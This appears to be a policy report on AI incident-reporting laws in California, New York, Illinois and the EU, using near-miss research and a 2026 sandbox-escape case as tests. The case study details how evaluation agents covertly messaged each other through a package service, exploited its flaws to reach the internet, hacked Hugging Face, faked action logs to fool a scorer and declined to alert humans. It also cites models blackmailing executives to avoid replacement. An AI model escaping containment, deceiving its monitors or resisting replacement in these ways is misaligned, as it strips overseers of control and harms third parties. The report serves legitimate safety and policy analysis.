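The idea that small events predict large ones predates nuclear power. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle with major injuries at the top, and many of them concluded that reducing the number of less serious accidents would also reduce the number of major injuries.

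Heinrich's ratio is less reliable than its fame suggests. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that the original records have not survived, so nobody can check them. The larger problem is that Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind, while managers applied the ratio to accidents in general. Someone who trips on a stair may get a bruise or a fractured skull, so the number of trips helps predict fractured skulls, but it doesn't help predict a boiler explosion.

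Later research mostly supports this distinction. *Fatal and Non-fatal Occupational Accidents* (Salminen et al., 1992) compared the two kinds of accident in Finland and found that their causes differed. *Preventing Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Martin and Black, 2015) describes a study of seven large companies in which only about 21% of the less serious injuries could plausibly have been fatal or life-changing.

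Before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP was tracking the wrong small events. A panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. That rate measured falls and cuts, which could become less common even as the risk of an explosion grew.

Some minor events share their causes with serious ones. In *Accident Versus Near Miss Causation* (2004), Wright and van der Schaaf sorted the causes of British railway events into 21 types and compared them across events of differing severity. Only three types differed significantly. The causes may have matched so well because the reports covered one fairly uniform activity.

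The objection holds for reporting schemes that count everything that goes wrong. It is much less convincing against reports of events that share a mechanism with the feared accident. The nuclear programme selects for such events, so its event trees leave out minor workplace injuries.

### How people read a near miss

A precursor event doesn't help prevent a disaster if the people who see it conclude that all is well. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments that tested this. In one, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had made several poor decisions about an unmanned spacecraft, such as skipping a review to save time. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission went well, a design flaw caused a problem and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun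 happened to be, or the same flaw destroyed the mission.

Participants who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the clean success did, and much more highly than those who read about the failure. But the escape and the failure involved the same flaw, and their outcomes differed because of the sun, which the manager could not control.

In another experiment, people controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were much more likely to drive on, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage. They felt safer after the near misses, even though they had not concluded that damage was less likely.

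This bias depends partly on how the event is described. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more careless after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, but not after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. A company might report the same AI incident as "the monitor contained the escape" or as "the agent was one command from deleting the database."

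Engineers can come to accept a warning sign as normal over years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to touch them, but it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The engineers investigated, found what they thought was an adequate margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When the damage recurred, it fell within the range they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

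In Vaughan's account, the engineers recorded the damage and discussed it in formal reviews before later flights, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before. She rejects the popular story that managers knowingly broke the rules. More reporting inside the organisation would not obviously have helped, because the engineers had already reported the damage and people had agreed on what it meant.

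The flights did contain a usable warning. The presidential commission on the accident found O-ring damage on all four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F or lower, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or higher. The night before the launch, the engineers argued against flying in the cold, but they focused on flights with damage, and the effect of temperature was hard to see in those alone. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, also used the undamaged flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A scheme that collected only reports of damage would have missed the undamaged flights, which supplied much of the evidence.

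These studies make a decent case for sending reports to people outside the company, who have not spent years getting used to the problem. But outsiders may also fail to act, as the NRC did when it had the report before Three Mile Island.

### What carries over to AI

Nobody has measured the chance that an AI's escape from a sandbox turns into a serious accident, that stolen model weights lead to mass deaths, or that a model which deceives its developer goes on to escape control. AI therefore has no conditional probabilities like the ones the NRC calculates. Any estimate of these chances is an opinion, however well informed, so the objection that pre-harm reports are speculative is correct on this point.

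Part of the reason is that AI has no agreed fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce a given accident. This need not rule out prediction, since the NRC started with simple models. Sattison recounts that they used one standard set of event trees for each of the two main reactor designs, included only four kinds of starting event, and ignored most differences between plants. But the NRC's analysts knew which accident they were worried about, and they knew from physics that the fuel would overheat if it lost its cooling. An AI disaster could involve an attack on a power grid, help with a biological weapon or something nobody has listed, and each would need a different tree.

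The branches would also need probabilities. The NRC could count how often a type of pump failed and divide by the number of attempts to start it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a version of the nuclear method for general-purpose AI, but its probabilities come mainly from the assessors' judgement. The method can help a company think through its risks, but it would not persuade anyone who already suspects that the risks are imaginary.

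Estimating the risk per precursor event requires a count of those events, and it isn't clear how to count them. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If an agent tries 500 passwords in an hour, that could count as one precursor event or 500, and the estimated risk per event would differ by a factor of 500. Aviation has better figures. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. There is no such estimate for sandbox escapes, so nobody could work out the true total from the number reported.

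Models also change much faster than reactors. A plant runs for decades, and a valve that stuck in 1977 was a fair guide to how similar valves might behave in 1979. An AI company may replace a model within months, perhaps before anyone has finished analysing what it did. Some findings would still apply to the next model, such as that a network rule was badly written or that agents are habitually given more permissions than they need, but an estimate of how often the old model abused those permissions probably would not.

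Unlike a reactor valve, an AI model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put models in a fictional company where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers could not control what the model concluded, and its statements do not prove what it believed. If the comparison does reflect how models behave, a failure rate measured in obvious tests could be too low by a factor of about eight.

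Multiplying probabilities, as in the invented valve example, also assumes that the defences fail independently, which nuclear engineers know is not always true. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the two breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor both failed to open. The same mechanical fault had jammed both, and it did so again three days later. A company that used one copy of an AI model to monitor another would run a similar risk. If each copy misses a certain kind of attack 1% of the time, the chance that both miss it could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000, if their misses are independent, to 1 in 100, if they always miss the same attacks. Even 1 in 100 could be too low if the monitored copy tried to deceive its monitor.

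In other respects AI is easier to study than a reactor. Nobody could repeat the Davis-Besse event at full power to find out whether the core would melt, but a developer that has kept the model and the logs can sometimes rebuild the test environment, restart the agent just before a monitor stopped it, and let it run with the monitor off. Suppose it does this 200 times with a dummy database, and the agent deletes the database six times. The estimated probability of deletion is then 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. This conditional probability applies to one model in one situation, so it is much narrower than what the NRC calculates, but it is based on direct observation. Lynch and colleagues measured their blackmail rates similarly, by running the same scenario repeatedly.

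In a rerun, the agent may recognise that the database is a dummy, and the developer can't restore other people's servers to their state that day. Investigators can learn almost nothing about one-in-a-million risks from a few hundred runs. The logs may also be incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of current agents may not let investigators trace what happened, especially when several agents work together, and that the company running a system may be unable to see everything users gave it. Keeping more data would help investigators but would also mean storing more of what users type. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as still immature.

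An incident report can be useful even if nobody knows how to score it when it is filed. The NRC's first precursor study, published in 1982, used reports that plants had been filing since 1969, years before the programme existed. Analysts could use them because the reactors were still there and the reports recorded which parts had failed. AI reports filed in 2026 could be useful in the same way, but only if somebody also keeps the logs and a working copy of the model, because the company may have retired the model long before analysts have a scoring method.

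## How AI laws came to require harm before a report

California came close to making developers report AI failures before anyone was hurt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required reports based on increased risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In July 2025 its successor, SB 53, had three reporting triggers that did not require harm, but only one remained when Newsom signed the bill in September. New York passed a law with a risk-based trigger in 2025, then replaced the trigger with California's definition. Illinois adopted much the same definition in 2026.

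### SB 1047 and increased risk

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the version of June 2024. A developer had to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through one of four kinds of event:

- a model autonomously doing something no user had asked for
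- theft, misuse, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm

The developer had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it. A critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to report even if no such harm had occurred. The version the legislature eventually passed kept nearly the same definition, according to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

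This still did not require developers to report every failure. If an agent left its sandbox and staff shut it down within a minute, the escape would fit the list, as a failure of controls or as autonomous behaviour. But the developer could argue that the escape had left the risk of mass casualties no higher than before.

Newsom's veto is weak evidence that this trigger was unacceptable. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he criticised the bill for singling out models by cost and size, regardless of their use, and did not mention the incident definition. He also agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

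### What changed in SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the earlier bill, tried again in 2025. His new bill listed specific events and dropped the general test of increased risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the list as the committee amended it in July, which differs a good deal from the list in the California Legislature's final text.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Signed law |
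|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or tampering with or theft of them | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable once the harm occurs | The same, but fewer kinds of catastrophe count |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
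| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls | Reportable outside tests designed to provoke it | The same, but only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A model crossing one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not on the list |

The analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, *SB 53* (2025), says the change limited certain categories to events that "actually result in harm", but only the category for model weights newly required harm. The category for loss of control already required it, though property damage was no longer enough. If an agent escaped and destroyed $500 million of equipment without injuring anyone, its developer would have had to report it under the July draft but probably would not have to under the law.

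The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. In July it covered a cyberattack that a model conducted or assisted. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the definition might exclude a billion-dollar attack in which a criminal directed the model.

San Francisco Public Press, which followed the bill through its final weeks, dates the change on model weights to 5 September. It describes the July draft as covering intrusions that could lead to safety risks, but that draft had no risk condition. An engineer who opened the weights file a day after their permission expired would arguably have triggered a report. The legislature therefore had a reasonable case for narrowing the category. It could have added a test of increased risk, as it did for deception, but it required an injury instead.

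That requirement is awkward to apply to the theft of a model, because any injury may come long afterwards. If somebody used a stolen copy a year later to help poison a town's water, the developer would first have to discover that its model was involved, although the copy ran on machines it could not access. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilisation, told the newspaper that the theft itself should be a "red flag" for the authorities because it leads to the injuries.

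The trigger for danger thresholds was the earliest, since it required no failure. Developers set these thresholds themselves to mark when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold. The July draft would have required a developer to tell the attorney general when its model first crossed such a threshold. Some of this information still becomes public under the law, because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

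### Who asked for the harm requirement

The public record does not show who asked for it. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who was responsible for individual edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions".

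In its second analysis of the bill, dated 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the harm requirement among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", without naming who raised them. The list also included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The letters the committee quotes do not settle the question either. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association commented on the amended text, and their remaining complaint about incident reporting was that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. Anthropic's letter of support lists incident reporting among the bill's requirements but does not discuss what counts as an incident.

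The bill's stated purpose stayed the same when the trigger for reporting changed. In both July and September, the committee wrote that reporting would help people identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The law's opening findings likewise refer to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The new trigger can still partly serve that purpose, because a single injury caused by loss of control is reportable and might come well before a disaster. But unless the failure involves deception, the law can give early warning only if a smaller harm comes first.

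### The one trigger that does not require harm

Deception is now the only category that can produce a report before any harm. All of these conditions must hold:

1. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques".
2. It uses them against its own frontier developer.
3. It does so "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
4. This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
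5. It happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Many worrying failures would not meet these conditions. An agent that breaks a rule in full view of its monitors has not deceived its developer, and neither has one that lies to get into another company's server. However, the exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out this kind of deception, so a model that hid its actions from its developer during an ordinary coding test could still meet the definition.

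The condition about catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to apply. Suppose an agent deletes entries from its activity log so that staff cannot see what it did. If the entries recorded an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have a strong reason to report. If they recorded a forbidden shortcut in a programming task, the other conditions might all hold, but a company lawyer could reasonably say that the episode did not demonstrate a higher risk of more than 50 deaths. A safety researcher might reply that a model which falsifies its log to hide something trivial could also do so to hide something serious. The law does not define "demonstrates" or "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the condition.

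California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident in any of the four categories, but they must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger. The committee's example of an incident that called for the faster notice was a developer discovering that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon. Under the final wording, that discovery does not clearly fit any of the four categories until the weapon hurts someone.

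Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the state has no routine process for revisiting the definition of "critical safety incident".

### New York's two definitions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California added its harm requirement. The two bills were fairly similar at that point. In September the California committee repeated a sentence from July saying that they defined critical incidents similarly, but by then they differed on whether a theft of model weights had to hurt someone to count as one.

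The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, as recorded in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025), defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. Theft of model weights was therefore reportable without any injury, but only if it provided that evidence. Two accounts describe the bill somewhat more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed unauthorised access to model weights as a trigger in its own right, and San Francisco Public Press wrote that the bill required reports even when there was only a potential for serious harm.

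The four kinds of event came almost word for word from SB 1047, but the test of risk was slightly different. SB 1047 covered incidents that increased the risk, while New York covered incidents that provided evidence of an increased risk. New York's test suits precursor events better. If staff catch an escaped agent within a minute, the escape may not make the world more dangerous, but it can still be good evidence that the sandbox is weaker, or the agent more capable, than anybody had thought.

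A New York developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. It could not have waited for its own investigation to finish.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism is understandable for the incident definition, which included any autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" if it supplied the necessary evidence of risk. But she was objecting to the bill's obligations in general, which does not show that she specifically wanted companies to wait for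 harm before reporting.

The amendment did require harm in most cases. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the text of the Assembly version, repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's four categories with the same conditions. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline, including the "reasonable belief" rule, and adds California's 24-hour notice for imminent danger. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. (The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. On a literal count that was 19 March, so New York may have had a risk-based reporting duty for about a week.)

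The new definition is broader in one respect. If a company loses control of a model and even one person is hurt, it must now report the injury, whereas the 2025 text required a report only if the event also gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. But the new definition no longer covers a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody, and it omits the general category for failed controls.

New York's law also leaves more room for later changes than California's does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and from 2028 it must produce an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that serve safety and transparency, which might allow it to ask for information about near misses without a new statute. A developer could object that such a rule would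 rewrite a definition the legislature had deliberately narrowed, and it isn't clear whether that objection would succeed.

### Illinois and the spread of California's wording

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of state laws. The Illinois law's four kinds of critical safety incident, as summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, match those in the California and New York laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* confirms that unauthorised access to model weights counts as such an incident only when it results in death or bodily injury.

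Illinois's deadlines follow New York's. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

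Illinois added a requirement for independent audits, which California had dropped. An auditor might well find an escape or a theft that the developer never had to report. But the audit report covers whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and a company can comply without disclosing a failure that doesn't meet the threshold for reporting.

When states use the same definition, a developer can train its staff on one list of events, and regulators can compare the reports they receive. But all three states also share the same gaps. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls New York's rapid alignment with California an example of the "Sacramento Effect". What developers must report in New York and Illinois, as well as in California, now largely depends on amendments that California's legislature made in the last weeks of a session,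 for reasons nobody has fully explained.

### The European Union

The EU's rules developed separately, and they also rely mainly on harm. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
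- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A breach of rights doesn't have to injure anyone physically, so a recruitment system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could be reportable. An escape from a sandbox would not be reportable if it broke nothing and violated nobody's rights.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in machinery. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits of two, ten and 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The two-day limit also applies to a widespread infringement of EU law.

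Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show compliance, sets the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside system. For companies that signed the code, the EU therefore has a reporting trigger close to the one California removed on 5 September.

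The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of the rules on high-risk systems too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, some until as late as August 2028.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
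| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | One of four kinds of event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | No | 72 hours |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Five kinds of event, including any unauthorised access to model weights | For two of the five | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| California SB 53, as signed | Four kinds of critical safety incident | For three of the four | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
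| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Critical harm, or one of four kinds of event that gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it | No | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | California's four categories | For three of the four | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The same four categories in substance | For three of the four | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
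| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk system | Yes, although a breach of fundamental rights counts | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach linked to a general-purpose model | Not for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach; otherwise 2, 10 or 15 days |

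## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a test of the law

On 16 July 2026, ten days after Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had run from start to finish, taking thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test.

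Nobody was hurt, but the agents left their sandbox, got past two companies' defences and kept going for days before their developer noticed. This is close to what supporters of pre-harm triggers had worried about. Their claim that harm-based laws miss such failures holds up well in this case, but it is much less certain that an earlier report would let someone act in time.

### What the agents did

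OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

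Some of the tasks are probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another through the package service and reach the internet by exploiting flaws in it.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, and then carried on. A search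 of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

The agents had surprisingly little to gain from the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. Most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

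By the end they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

### The signs OpenAI saw

The trouble had started on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and by 26 May agents were getting online through the service. Around that time a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the service as a message board, as well as cases of internet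 access that the company had not allowed.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and on 5 July investigators discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw that had given the agents control and told the software's maker. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

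The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, when agents were taking control of part of its own research network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

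OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why contact between the agents mattered. The outside investigation could not test this account. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out May, and the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security failure or the quality of its response.

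The investigators were also limited to six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model that had led the attack. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the break-in. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also acknowledge that they were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains very little about what OpenAI's staff knew.

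### California's four categories

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the break-in with California's definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the three categories that require harm do not apply.

**Access to model weights.** Even if the agents had copied a model's weights, OpenAI would not have had to report the event under this category, because nobody was hurt.

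**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, which puts it well below the law's $1 billion threshold.

**Loss of control** best describes the event in ordinary language, since the agents acted outside their limits for 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them. But the category again requires a death or an injury. The July 2025 draft of the law also counted property damage, so the event might have qualified under that draft if the cost of rebuilding servers counted as damage.

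Arnold and Llerena thought it doubtful that the break-in counted as deception of the developer, because all of that category's conditions must hold at once. When they wrote, nobody outside the companies knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The investigators' findings, published about a month later, make the deception much clearer. At least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, such as one showing an agent running one command when it had actually run another. These were small tests of the technique, and the investigators found no sign that any agent had used it on a large scale.

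It is less clear that the agents did this "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning about faked records was always about fooling the automated scorer, and that agents rarely seemed to want to avoid detection by people. A lawyer could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor. But the agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's, which fits the wording better. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs used by its graders and monitors. That may not matter legally, since the statute refers to the purpose of the deception and doesn't clearly require it to succeed.

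*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, misreads the law in giving another reason why it did not apply. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category. A developer would still have to report a death that an escaped agent caused during a test. Even within the deception category, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. ExploitGym measures hacking, and as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, its design did not anticipate an attack on a real company.

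Developers often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards, so a general exemption for testing would leave out some of the failures that a regulator most needs to hear about. California's law has no such exemption. The gap to fix is that it has no category for a dangerous escape that injures nobody.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of mass casualties. One could reasonably reply that the law's list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading its developer's control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and that OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot".

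The company could answer that the agents were running without its usual protections. In tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses with its public products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. That is a fair point about the risk to ordinary users, but a weaker one about the risk from future tests.

The deadline adds a practical problem. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a 15-day period would have ended on 4 August. By then the outside investigators had made only the first of their three visits. They did not receive a nearly complete set of transcripts until mid-August, and they used about $400,000 of computing to analyse the data. OpenAI could search its own records sooner, but it would still have had to answer hard questions about deception and risk before it knew whether it had to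 report. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because governments require reports in order to get that information.

### The state's answer

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The findings about faked records came out 16 days later, so unless OpenAI had privately told the office more, the office judged the deception category without the most relevant evidence.

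A spokesperson for the office later defended the law, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law correctly, and the limit is sensible. If a thief tricked an employee of an AI company into revealing a password and then copied the payroll, the state would learn nothing about AI from a report. Another California law already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

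But the defence doesn't fit this case very well. In July the AI company's own models carried out the break-in, and a legislature can separate the two situations without much difficulty. SB 1047 did so by listing a model's autonomous behaviour as one kind of reportable incident. The office has to apply the definition it was given, so the criticism belongs with the legislature that wrote it and the governor who signed it.

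Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to change that definition on their own initiative.

### Whether an earlier trigger would have helped

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the break-in itself, which combined a failure of controls with autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested. But a report under the bill would have come too late to help Hugging Face. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report, so OpenAI would have had until 23 July to notify the state, two days after it disclosed the incident publicly.

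The reporting requirement could have prevented the break-in only if it had applied to one of the earlier signs. The table applies the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act to what OpenAI's staff saw and when. It shows how much time was left before 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

| What staff saw | Date | Report due | Time left | Evidence of catastrophic risk |
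|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | About 29 May | Six weeks | Weak |
| Scanning of the internal network, traced to agents in a hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 11 days | Arguable |
| Administrator control of the package service | 5 July | 8 July | Three days | Stronger |
| Agents' link to the break-in | 20 July | 23 July | None | Strongest |

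The last column matters because neither bill made every escape reportable. Under SB 1047, an event was reportable only if it increased the risk of a critical harm. In late May, OpenAI could easily have argued that an agent looking for a missing file online had not increased that risk. Even on 5 July, it could have argued that its repairs had returned the risk to its earlier level.

The RAISE Act's original trigger was a better fit, since it covered events that gave evidence of an increased risk. Rebuilding the service did not remove the evidence that agents could find an unknown flaw and take over an internal system. If either trigger had produced a report before the break-in, it would most likely have been New York's, and the likeliest date is 8 July. (New York had replaced that trigger in March, so it could not have applied by then.)

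That report would have described a problem that OpenAI thought it had solved, on the same day that agents, back online through a different flaw, started a new message board. An official reading it would have had three days to doubt a repair that OpenAI's security staff trusted and persuade the company to halt its tests again.

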